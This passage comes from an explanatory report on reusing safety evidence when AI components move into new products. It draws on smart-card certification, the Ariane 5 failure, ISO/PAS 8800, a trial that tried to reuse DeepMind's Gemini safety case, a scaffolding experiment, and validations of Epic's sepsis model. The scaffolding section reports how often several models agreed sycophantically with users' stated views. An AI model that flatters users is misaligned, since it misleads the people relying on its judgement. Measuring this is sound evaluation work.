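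The reuse procedure is called composite evaluation. The chip maker supplies instructions for secure use and a security target, which describes the chip's security properties and functions. The laboratory that evaluated the chip writes a special report on the attacks it considered, the tests it ran and how well the chip's defences worked. This report goes to the laboratory and certification body that assess the card, but not to the company that writes the card's software, so the chip maker can provide sensitive evidence without giving it to a customer. An AI supplier might want a similar arrangement for the results of attacks on its models.

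The Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation for Smart Cards and similar devices* (2018), guidance from European certification bodies, sets out the work of the card's evaluator:

1. Compare the security targets of the chip and the card for conflicts. If the card needs 2,048-bit encryption keys and the chip supports both 1,024 and 2,048 bits, they match.
2. Confirm that the card contains the certified version of the chip and the evaluated version of the software, with the prescribed settings.
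3. Check that the software follows the chip maker's instructions. If it departs from one, its developer must explain why the card is still secure.
4. Test the security functions on real cards. Nobody needs to repeat the chip's own functional tests.
5. Look for weaknesses in the combination and confirm the analysis by attacking the card.

These tasks remain even when the chip and the software both have certificates. Common Criteria offers another method for combining two certified products, in which the evaluator concentrates on the interaction between them. But this method only supports claims of resistance to attackers of fairly modest ability, and bank cards must resist more capable ones.

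The Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024), written for a newer version of Common Criteria, requires the report on the chip to be at most 18 months old when the card's evaluator submits the full results of the attack tests. If a card builds on several layers of earlier evaluations, the limit applies to the oldest report. The certification body can also require a new assessment sooner if there is a major advance in attack methods. Under the 2018 guidance, an out-of-date report required either a renewed analysis of the chip's weaknesses or a statement from the chip's certification body that the results still held.

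The chip's certificate must also be valid, but it can last much longer, so a chip can have a valid certificate while its attack results are too old to reuse. Eurosmart (2022), an industry association, put the maximum at five years under the EU scheme that was then about to start. The EU now maintains its own versions of the composite rules. One document, updated in December 2025, covers the older Common Criteria, and another, from ENISA (2025), covers the 2022 version.

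The 2018 guidance states that the report with the time limit contains nothing about functional tests. That makes sense, because an unchanged chip that encrypted correctly two years ago should still do so, but attackers have had two years to find new methods. The same difference applies to AI components. The detection module will produce the same score on the same warehouse pictures next year, but evidence that a language model resists manipulation may be out of date within months.

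### Ariane 5: working software on a new flight path

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket swerved off course less than 40 seconds into its launch sequence, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of an independent inquiry board, traced the loss to a guidance unit with practically the same design, especially in its software, as one flying on Ariane 4.

The unit, called an inertial reference system, measures the rocket's orientation and movement. It sends the results to the main computer, which steers by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby.

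Before launch, the unit must work out which way is down and which way is north while the rocket stands still. This alignment has no purpose after lift-off, but the software continued it for about 40 seconds of flight. The feature was introduced more than ten years earlier so that controllers of an earlier Ariane could halt the countdown in its last seconds and restart without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They had used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the rocket would have the same software as Ariane 4. The board presumed that people thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

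In the alignment software, a value called the horizontal bias depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had analysed such conversions and found seven variables that could cause an error. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias. The board heard that they left some unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They had reasoned that these three were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

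For Ariane 4 the conclusion was correct, because its early flight path kept the horizontal bias within the limit. But the board found no evidence that anyone had used flight-path data to analyse the unprotected variables, and no justification in the source code for leaving them unprotected. The partners had agreed to the assumption, but the documentation was so large that outside reviewers were unlikely to notice it.

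Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, when the alignment function had about ten seconds left to run, the horizontal bias exceeded the limit in the standby unit. That unit shut down its processor, as its specification required, and the active unit did the same about a twentieth of a second later. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated the data as flight measurements and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the air tore off its boosters, and it destroyed itself as designed.

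Both units had the same software, and therefore the same design error, so neither could take over when the other shut down. Shutting down would have been reasonable if only one unit had suffered a random hardware fault.

#### The omitted tests

The supplier had tested the unit in harsher environmental conditions than those expected on Ariane 5, but nobody had tested it with Ariane 5's countdown and flight path. The partners had agreed to leave the flight path out of the unit's requirements, so tests against those requirements did not have to include it. Testers could not fully reproduce the flight on the ground, but they could have put the unit on a turntable and fed it simulated acceleration signals. The board concluded that such a test would have exposed the failure.

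The project had another opportunity when it simulated complete flights with much of the real control equipment. The original plan included the guidance units, but in 1992 the project decided to replace them with software models. It gave several reasons:

- The units should count as fully qualified already.
- The artificial test signals would not be precise enough.
- Only a model could imitate certain failures.
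- The units worked in steps of one millisecond and the simulator in steps of six, which complicated the connection.

The board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but it saw a definite risk in assuming that the unit's own qualification, or its earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated it for the new rocket. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with data from the flight, and it failed in the same way.

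#### Which steps would have caught the fault

Checking the software's version would not have helped, because the project had deliberately kept the software that worked on Ariane 4. Other steps in the four procedures might have helped.

| Procedure | Relevant step | Condition for catching the fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars | Check every assumption of use against the new vehicle | The supplier has listed the limit on horizontal bias |
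| Aircraft | Identify functions the new system doesn't need, and how to deactivate them | Someone recognises that alignment serves no purpose in flight |
| Aircraft | Test how the software handles values outside the expected range | Testers try a large enough horizontal velocity |
| Railways | Fulfil each application condition or pass it on | The supplier has listed the limit |
| Smart cards | Test the finished product, not only a simulation | The test includes the new flight path |

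The steps for cars and railways would have worked only if the supplier had written the limit down, because an integrator could otherwise have checked every listed assumption and still lost the rocket. If the limit had been stated, an engineer could have compared it with the planned flight path and found the problem on paper. The board found that the unit's specification did not state the restrictions that resulted from its design, and argued that this should be mandatory for every mission-critical device.

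The aircraft guidance on unneeded functions looks more promising. The FAA's circular treats them as a common problem in reuse, because a component often has functions that its first customer needed and later ones don't. An engineer could have asked why alignment was running in flight without knowing anything about 16-bit integers. The board's first recommendation was to switch alignment off immediately after lift-off.

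Testing the real unit on the new flight path depends least on anyone's foresight. The testers would have needed to know only how Ariane 5 would fly, which the integrator knew better than anyone. They would not have needed to know about the hidden limit, or even that the alignment function existed. Integration testing can therefore reveal assumptions missing from the supplier's paperwork, as well as check the paperwork itself.

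### Conditions that fit in a sentence

All four procedures let an integrator reuse evidence only for an identified version of the part and under stated conditions. Someone has to document how the new product meets those conditions, and the integrator remains responsible for testing the part inside the product, even if an outside laboratory does the work. An AI supplier could adopt nearly all of this now. It could publish a list of assumptions, record exactly which model it tested, and notify customers of faults.

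The hard part is deciding which conditions to list. These industries mostly deal with behaviour that engineers can specify fully enough to check, such as the maximum length of a cable or the time limit of a restart circuit. One short condition would have saved Ariane 5: the horizontal bias must not exceed 32,767. Nobody wrote it down, but an engineer who examined the conversion could have worked it out.

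Nobody can work out the equivalent condition for the detection module by reading its weights. Its supplier can state the range of light levels and camera heights it tested, but has no complete list of the clothes, postures and partly hidden bodies that the network recognises. The aircraft procedure's tests for unexpected inputs also depend on engineers being able to say which inputs are expected. An ordinary input check would accept a picture of a patient under a blanket, because its size and format are correct and every pixel is in the normal range. ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's specification for AI safety, has to address this problem as well as those that ISO 26262 already covers.

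Smart cards are the most similar to AI components, because no one can list every attack on a chip in advance. Certification bodies reuse the chip's functional tests because those tests check specified behaviour, but they require new attack tests on each finished card and put a time limit on earlier attack results.

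## Writing the conditions of use for an AI component

The hospital company needs a written description of the detection module to check its robot against, even if that description can't cover all the module's limits. Most software comes with a description of its interface. For example, the robot might send the module a colour image of a certain size, and the module might return a list of boxes, one around each person it finds, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. If every supplier used the same interface, a robot maker could replace one module with another without rewriting any software, but it would still know very little about whether the new module was safe.

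### What a software interface leaves out

A program can check that two products use the same data format, but not that their makers attach the same meaning to the data. A confidence score of 0.9 might mean that nine out of ten bounding boxes with that score contain a person, or only that this box is more likely to contain a person than one scored 0.8. The supplier might measure distances from the camera and the robot maker from the front bumper. An empty list of detections might mean that the corridor is clear or that the lens is too dirty for the module to detect anything. If the route planner always assumed a clear corridor, the robot would keep driving in both cases.

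In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) want interfaces to specify, among other things, units, coordinate systems, how long a result stays valid, and how a component reports an unknown result. A component that reports a pedestrian should also supply its evidence, its uncertainty and the conditions under which its predictions should be reliable. The paper is a research agenda, so it has no measurements of how many accidents this would prevent.

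Even with all these additions, an interface would not describe how the module behaves, because nobody has written a rule for which arrangements of pixels show a person. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) points out that unit tests and modular design depend on such specifications as much as formal proofs do.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

An assume-guarantee contract lets engineers specify part of a component's behaviour without describing all of it. It consists of assumptions about the component's surroundings and a guarantee that the component meets if those assumptions hold. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that issues refunds. The contract assumes that a separate policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and it guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit.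 Carmakers' assumptions of use and railway application conditions serve the same purpose as the contract's assumptions, but in less formal language.

*ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learnt parts, treats a contract as the logical statement "if A, then G" and defines the probability that a run of the system satisfies it. Any run in which A fails satisfies the contract automatically, so this probability can mislead when a component moves to a new product. Suppose A holds in 60% of a robot's runs, and the module delivers G in 90% of those. The probability of satisfying the contract is 1 − 0.6 × 0.1, or 94%. In a darker hospital, where A holds in only 10% of runs, the probability rises to 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99%, although the guarantee now covers only one run in ten. An integrator therefore needs to know how often G follows when A holds, which the supplier can measure,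 and how often A holds in the new product, which only the integrator can find out.

In the refund example, A concerns another piece of software, and the company can check whether that software's answers are valid. For the detection module, A concerns anything that might appear in front of a camera. The supplier could require at least 100 lux of light, which the hospital company can measure with a cheap meter, but no list of such conditions would be complete. The supplier could instead require that images resemble its test images. That might be enough to ensure G, but no one can say what the network treats as a resemblance, so an integrator could not check it. It is therefore hard to write conditions that are sufficient and that an integrator can check.

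The supplier also has a commercial reason to make A narrow. If A requires everyone to wear a high-visibility vest, the supplier can honestly guarantee a very low miss rate, and every failure in a hospital becomes the integrator's responsibility.

A perception contract is a version of these contracts for modules that interpret sensor data. For each true state of the world, it gives the set of outputs that the module might produce. If a person is 4 metres away, the contract might allow any reported distance from 3.7 to 4.4 metres. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* requires the contract to hold over only part of the possible environment, and checks it against recorded inputs and outputs because the network is too complex to analyse directly. The guarantee is therefore only as good as the sample of recordings. The contract is also defined for a particular control system and the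 states that system must stay in, so someone would have to revise a contract written for the warehouse truck before using it for the hospital robot.

Contracts can also be specific to a situation. *CUBICS* uses a separate contract for each situation, but leaves combining contracts across several components to future work.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and the stop-sign detector

ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's AI safety specification, supplements ISO 26262. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), an "AI system" in this specification contains one or more "AI components", each either a model or a routine that processes a model's inputs or outputs. The whole detection module would therefore be an AI system. Its network would fall under ISO/PAS 8800, while a conventional routine that resizes images would remain under ISO 26262.

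The developer must define the inputs the AI system has to handle and derive safety requirements for the system. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists recommended starting points, including the vehicle's requirements for the AI system, safety analyses, and weaknesses discovered in operation. If the finished system doesn't fully meet a requirement, or meets it for only some inputs, the developer must report this to the team responsible for the vehicle. The developer must also assess differences between the computers used for development and those in the vehicle, and validate the system again after installation.

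*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, works through the example of a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car on UK roads. Hawkins defines the detector's inputs in two ways. The syntactic input space covers the data, such as image size and resolution. The semantic input space covers the roads, weather and other surroundings in which the car must drive safely. An ordinary software interface describes only the syntactic input space.

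The detector's accuracy target comes from the car:

1. Safety engineers decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles.
2. From the number of signs the car is likely to pass, they calculate the acceptable chance of missing any one of them.
3. The camera's frame rate and the car's decision rules determine in how many frames the detector has to find each sign.
4. The car's maximum speed and worst-case braking determine how far away it has to do so.

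The detector must therefore find and correctly locate the sign in 95% of frames where one stands within 80 metres. The sign's reported position must be within 1.2 metres of its true position, and there is a separate limit on false alarms. Every step in deriving these requirements depends on facts about this car, so another carmaker could reuse the measurements but not the target.

The 95% figure also doesn't show whether the misses are spread across all signs or concentrated on a few, which a second carmaker would need to know. If each sign appears in the same number of frames, a detector that misses 5% of frames at random meets the target, and so does one that finds 19 out of 20 signs in every frame but never finds the twentieth. When the misses are random, the car nearly always gets another chance to see the sign a moment later, whereas with the other detector it drives through one junction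 in twenty without detecting the sign. A declaration should therefore state how many signs, or people, the detector missed for long enough to matter.

Hawkins converts the targets for missed signs, false alarms and position into a single requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. A single score makes it convenient to compare candidate models within one project, but another customer might care much more about false alarms and could not work out the false alarm rate from it.

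The detector must reach 0.90 across a range of conditions. Hawkins's simplified list has six features: rain, fog, glare, background light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage to it. Each has three or four levels, which makes 1,728 combinations. The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of traffic sign. On average, that is roughly 30 images per combination, and fewer than one per combination for each kind of sign. Some combinations can't occur, and Hawkins fills gaps with synthetic images. But adding one more feature with four levels would quadruple the number of combinations, and a hospital has many more relevant features than a road sign.

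The chosen model kept its score above 0.90 until artificial haze reached 0.5 on the test's scale. Hawkins suggests that such findings could lead the developers to limit how much fog the car may drive in, which would turn a test result into a condition of use. Someone would first have to convert the haze setting into metres of visibility, because the car can't measure real fog on an image-editing scale.

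The example also involves some reuse. The developers started from a network in an autonomous truck and trained it further, because they judged that the two vehicles would meet sufficiently similar scenes. Their images came from Germany, so they removed signs that UK roads don't have. They also checked that the two cameras were comparable. This reuse saved training effort. For the final tests, people outside the development team assembled a new dataset, and the example doesn't rely on the truck's test results.

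*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for presuming that someone has already turned the vehicle's acceptable risk into targets for its AI. The paper argues that no one has done this for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in limited conditions and can ask a driver to take over. A supplier that doesn't yet know the vehicle is in a worse position, and has to assume a target and list it among its assumptions of use.

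### Google DeepMind's safety case as a component case

Companies that buy general-purpose language models usually get much less than this. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-week trial involving an invented company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that share a workspace with people, for instance in car factories. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software. The researchers tried to use DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 as a component safety case, which a customer can build into the safety case for its own product.

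This did not work, for three reasons. First, DeepMind's claim applied to deployment inside Google and relied on arrangements there that customers don't receive with the model. Second, the harm threshold was far too high, because the outside reviewers had taken "severe harm" to mean losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million, with no deaths and at most one casualty. Third, DeepMind and the reviewers had identified objections that nobody had resolved. One, still open in the trial, was that a scaffold, tools or memory might give the model abilities it lacked when DeepMind tested it.

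The trial had limits. RobotCorp doesn't exist, the team gathered little of the evidence its own case would need, and one of its members had led the earlier review of DeepMind's case. But anyone can confirm the mismatches in deployment and harm threshold by comparing the two claims.

Evidence that a model stays below a harm threshold carries over to higher thresholds but not to lower ones. Evidence that a model can't cause a $10 million loss would also satisfy a customer whose limit is $1 billion. However, a model that could never cause a billion-dollar loss might still cause a $50 million one every month. A supplier with many customers should probably test against the lowest threshold any of them is likely to need.

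RobotCorp's draft claim covers only the next three months. It puts the agent's chance of causing unacceptable harm at less than 1 in 10,000, although the team admits that nobody derived this number. The claim applies to one configuration of model version, scaffold and permissions. If any of these changes, for example from Gemini 2.5 to 2.6, the company must revalidate the agent before it may add code to products again. Until then, the agent may only propose changes. The company counts harm over the whole life of the products, because code written during those three months could run in robots for years.

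Barrett and colleagues ask AI developers to supply the following with their models:

- the assumptions under which a safety claim holds, and what it obliges the integrator to do, following the example of the car and railway industries;
- descriptions of how the model fails and how someone might attack it, with reliability figures that show how much each failure matters;
- results of capability tests, tied to an identified configuration, in a form that integrators can use when designing their own safeguards.

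A supplier might object that a list of attacks would help attackers, but it could restrict that list to assessors, as smart-card makers do.

A claim that a model is incapable of serious harm in any setting would need fewer conditions and be much easier to reuse. Barrett and colleagues expect such claims to become impossible to defend for the most capable models. They also know of no component case arguing that a model is safe everywhere because it is aligned, meaning its aims match those its developers intended. Customers will therefore need conditions of use for some time.

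### A sample declaration

A declaration for the detection module could fit on a page. All the figures in this one are invented.

| Item | Declaration |
| --- | --- |
| Configuration | Version 4.2 with 8-bit weights, a reporting threshold of 0.6 and the supplier's image-resizing routine |
| Input range | Colour images of 1,280 × 720 pixels, 15 per second; camera 1.2 to 2 metres above the floor; light of 100 to 1,000 lux; adults 2 to 20 metres away |
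| Failure rates by situation | Standing adults in vests: 0.4% of frames missed (1,200 people). Crouching adults: 3% (90 people). Half-hidden adults: 6% (150 people). Missed for a full second or longer: 1, 2 and 6 people respectively |
| No test results | Children, wheelchair users, people lying down, gowns, blankets, direct sunlight |
| Known failure modes | Often misses people behind plastic film; sometimes reports a coat on a hook as a person |
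| Required safeguards | A separate sensor that stops the machine before contact; a planner that treats a missing result as "unknown", not as "nobody there" |
| Harm threshold | Only for machines on which a miss by the module alone could cause at most a minor injury |
| Expiry | 12 months after testing, or sooner if the supplier reports a serious new failure mode |
| Change notice | 60 days' notice of any change to the configuration; notice of serious faults within two working days |

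The hospital company would quickly find several problems. Its robot's camera is 90 centimetres above the floor, its wards are darker than 100 lux at night, and people step out of doorways less than 2 metres away. The supplier has no test results for children or wheelchair users. The company would also need to reconsider the harm threshold, because patients are frailer than warehouse workers. The module may still work in a hospital, but the supplier's evidence does not cover these differences.

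The numbers of people tested matter as much as the percentages. Fifty thousand frames of one man walking up and down an aisle would give a precise miss rate only for that man.

Change notice matters most when the supplier runs the model on its own computers. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that many AI applications depend on language models that another company maintains and may update without telling anyone. The integrator can't keep the tested configuration in place the way an aircraft maker can with certified software. A declaration for such a model should also promise continued access to the old version while customers test the new one.

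A good contract could reduce the testing needed after an update. Zheng and colleagues argue that the complete system need not be verified again if the new component demonstrably satisfies the same contracts and interface obligations. This holds for the properties the contract covers. But a retrained detection module could keep its 0.4% miss rate and start missing different people. An integrator who had placed an extra sensor to cover the old blind spots would then be worse off, even though the module still met the contract.

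Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes a machine-readable format for safety claims. Each record contains a property, a description, a measure, a value, the evidence and the context. The evidence includes a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model file that changes if anyone alters it. An installation program could use the hash to reject a module that didn't match its declaration. In Zhao's example, the context lists the network's design, the dataset and a software version, which a computer can easily compare. A computer can't confirm from a file that a lobby has no direct sunlight, but Zhao allows for signed expert judgements where simple measures don't exist.

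### Reusing the argument with new evidence

A safety case also contains the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and this reasoning may be easier to reuse than the test results. After reviewing 112 studies, Lee and colleagues propose building safety cases from modules that work across systems and contexts. For each new use, the safety case's author keeps the argument and substitutes a new claim and new evidence.

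The warehouse argument might be that the module's miss rate is low enough in every listed situation, that the list covers the situations the truck will meet, and that the truck stops safely in any other situation. The hospital company could keep this reasoning and replace the aisles, vests and braking distances with its own. This would save drafting time, and the company would benefit from any gaps the warehouse assessor had found. It would still have to produce evidence for each step, and any gap the assessor had missed would now be in both safety cases.

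Such a gap could spread through the template for model updates, whose argument includes finding no statistically significant degradation from the previous version on safety benchmarks. If the old module misses 2 people out of 200 and the new one misses 6, the miss rate has tripled, but with so few misses the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard. A much worse module could therefore pass a small test. Elsewhere in the paper, Lee and colleagues use a better rule, which requires showing with stated confidence that any deterioration is smaller than a limit set in advance. An integrator should use that rule for updates as well.

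The case study applies one template to one system, a language model that replaces one of two human reviewers of government tenders. The study doesn't measure how much work the template would save on a second system.

Lee and colleagues also discuss arguments from similarity, in which a developer infers that a new system is safe because it resembles one with a good record. Their example is a diagnostic tool with the same model architecture and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years. They warn that such arguments weaken as the systems' designs or contexts diverge. The hospital robot would use the same network as the warehouse truck but in very different surroundings, so its maker would have to show that these differences don't affect how well the network finds people.

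## Checking how an unchanged model behaves in a new product

An integrator can find out whether a difference matters by changing one thing, keeping everything else fixed and running the same tests again. Researchers have done this, with varying degrees of control, for several changes that integrators make: putting new software around a model, moving a model to new hospitals, and combining parts that had each passed a test alone.

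### New software around the model

A supplier's published safety scores for a language model usually come from the bare model, with one question going in and one answer coming out. Customers often put the model in a scaffold that calls it several times, gives it tools, or has a second copy check the answer. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how far the scores change when that happens. The experiment used the February 2026 versions of six models and four sets of test questions:

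- BBQ tests for bias. It gives a short passage about people from different social groups and asks a question about them. Sometimes the passage doesn't contain the answer, and the model should say so.
- TruthfulQA tests whether the model repeats common misconceptions.
- XSTest and OR-Bench, which Gringras combined, mix dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. The model should refuse only the dangerous ones.
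- The sycophancy test has a user describe their views and then ask for the model's opinion. The model passes if it doesn't simply agree with the user.

Each model answered the questions alone and in three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and the first copy may revise it once. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each separately and combines the results.

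This produced 60,112 scored answers. The bare models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time, against 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Before collecting data, Gringras had registered that a scaffold would count as equivalent to the bare model if the difference was within 2 percentage points. ReAct and the critic were within that margin. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one extra failure for every 14 questions.

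The supplier's scores carried over on average to a product with a critic, but the nearly unchanged pooled score hid gains and losses. The critic raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.1 points and lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on the BBQ questions whose passage contained the answer. An integrator who relied on the pooled score could therefore miss a large loss of accuracy in a product that answers questions about documents.

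The models also reacted very differently to the same scaffold. This table shows what map-reduce did to each.

| Model | Change in overall score (points) | Sycophancy test passed, bare model | Sycophancy test passed, map-reduce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −15.5 | 49.0% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −15.1 | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | −6.9 | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| Mistral Large 2 | −6.1 | 32.2% | 33.4% |
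| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.8 | no data | no data |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.9 | 11.0% | 29.8% |

On the same sycophancy questions, Opus fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4 rose by 18.8. The average over five models rose by 0.4 points, which would have been useless to a buyer of either model. Gemini 3 Pro has no sycophancy results because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered the questions meant for it, and Gringras discarded those 2,000 answers. Integrators could easily make the same mistake, so they should record which model version answered each test.

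### Why map-reduce lowered the scores

Three of the four tests are multiple-choice, and map-reduce tended to drop the answer options. Of the 150 questions Gringras traced through the scaffold, 75 had recognisable options at the start. After the model split the questions, options appeared in none of the 150 first sub-questions, 3 of the 148 second ones and 5 of the 125 third ones. The model still had the whole question at the final step, but it had to choose an option using partial answers it had written without seeing the options.

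To test this explanation, Gringras put the options back into every sub-question for 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA items. Opus had answered 189 of them safely as a bare model and 157 with map-reduce. With the options restored, it answered 186 safely, recovering 91% of the loss. Restoring the options recovered 66% of the loss for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none for Llama 4. Missing options therefore explain much, but not all, of the loss in most models.

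Another possible cause of the sycophancy results is that the models' sub-questions sometimes repeated the user's politics, values or opinions. About half of the sets of sub-questions that Opus wrote did this. Opus passed 19% of the time with those sets and 46% of the time with the others. Llama 4 repeated the user's views about half as often. Gringras noticed this pattern only after the experiment and does not claim that it shows a cause.

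Software around the detection module could fail in a similar way. Suppose the hospital robot has a wide camera whose image is too large for the module, so the robot's software cuts each image into four tiles, runs the module on each tile and merges the results. If a person stood across the boundary between two tiles, the module would receive each half separately and might recognise neither, even though the network, its precision and its threshold matched the certificate. The integrator could find the problem by saving the images the module receives. Gringras recommends a similar audit for language models, tracing how many safety-critical instructions reach the last calls in the chain.

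Scaffolds of the same type can affect accuracy differently depending on their details. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, has a map-reduce scaffold that passes the original question to every sub-task. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, it lowered accuracy by 4 points, while the version in the main experiment lowered it by 28. Fifty questions are too few to rank the two precisely, but the gap shows that "uses map-reduce" is too vague for a declaration of conditions.

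Even the wording inside a scaffold can change the result. Gringras also compared chains that made the same four calls but contained different review instructions. Mild instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. Instructions to check aggressively for bias lowered it in all six, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral, mostly because the models more often said that a passage didn't contain the answer when it did. An integrator who adds a strict-sounding safety check should rerun the tests, because the check may do harm.

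### Changes in the test and changes in the model

Some of these shifts come from the way the tests work. Gringras gave five models 220 questions, each with and without answer options. The models passed the sycophancy test 33.7% of the time with the options and 53.3% without them. Without the options, scores were also about 5 points higher on BBQ and 6 points higher on TruthfulQA, but 9 points lower on a test of general knowledge. GPT-5.2 did best on the multiple-choice sycophancy questions, while Opus did best on the open-ended ones.

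A simple program scored the multiple-choice answers, and another language model judged the open-ended ones. Gringras therefore cautions that these gaps of roughly 5 to 20 points reflect the whole measurement method, not a change in how safe the models are. The same caution applies to the 7.3-point loss. Anyone who runs these tests on these scaffolds will see this loss, but a customer-service product where users type freely has no answer options that could be lost.

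If the supplier's original score came from multiple-choice questions, it is weak evidence about a product with open-ended conversations, whether or not that product uses a scaffold. The integrator needs to test the finished configuration on the kind of input the product's users will provide.

In the same experiment, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, while the choice of test explained 15.1%. The scaffold figure averages over all the models, so gains in one partly cancel losses in another. An integrator usually buys one model, and a supplier who cites the low figure hasn't shown that scaffolds hardly matter for that model.

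The results come only from simple scaffolds that Gringras wrote, which lacked the web access and long-term memory that many commercial agents have. The tests cover bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy, so they don't show other effects, such as whether a scaffold would help a model carry out a cyberattack. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus, one of the models tested. Leaving Opus out reduces the map-reduce loss to 5.6 points. The case for testing each configuration rests on how much the models differed, so it doesn't depend on the exact size of that loss.

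### Moving a sepsis model between hospitals

A model can also move to a new site while the software around it stays the same. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version had fixed coefficients, so each hospital used the same model. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported that Epic had developed and validated the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

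Researchers often measure such models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUC of 0.63 for 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, substantially worse than Epic's own figures. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs across several outside evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

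The definition of sepsis changed along with the site. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes and the researchers had defined its onset and timing differently. For a safety claim, this means that both the requirement and the context had changed. A hospital that compared only the two AUCs could not have told how much of the drop came from its patients and how much from the definition.

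In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version of Epic's model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, using the same definition of sepsis at each. The first version ran silently alongside it. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, and the second version did better at every one.

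| Second version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score above which the model catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients above that score who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

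Each hospital sets a score at which the software alerts a nurse, and that threshold doesn't transfer even though the AUCs are fairly close. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, while Emory's staff would have received many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. The detection module's threshold of 0.6 could have the same problem in dim wards.

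Wong and colleagues suspect that the model is better at recognising sepsis in patients who arrive with it than in those who develop it during their stay. The model performed worst at the two hospitals that specialise in complex cases, which had more patients who developed sepsis during their stay.

The last row of the table amounts to an assumption of use. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. Where the laboratory is slow, some patients meet the definition of sepsis before the model has produced a usable score. The share of sepsis cases in which this happened was three times as high at Michigan as at Emory. A new customer could check for this problem in advance by measuring how long its laboratory takes to return blood counts. Reweighting old test results for a different mix of patients would not reveal the problem.

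Models sometimes perform well at new sites. Duke University Hospital developed another sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, and researchers later evaluated it at four emergency departments of a different health system. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that the evaluation covered 205,005 encounters. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, describes the model's performance across health systems as strong but adds that such results remain uncommon. Testing at the second site was the only way to know whether Sepsis Watch would perform well there.

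The first Epic model is a reason for the robot company not to rely on the quantity of old evidence. The company would probably learn more from a few weeks in several hospitals, with the camera and module mounted on a trolley that staff push around. The module could record what it detects without controlling anything.

### Fine-tuning and lower precision

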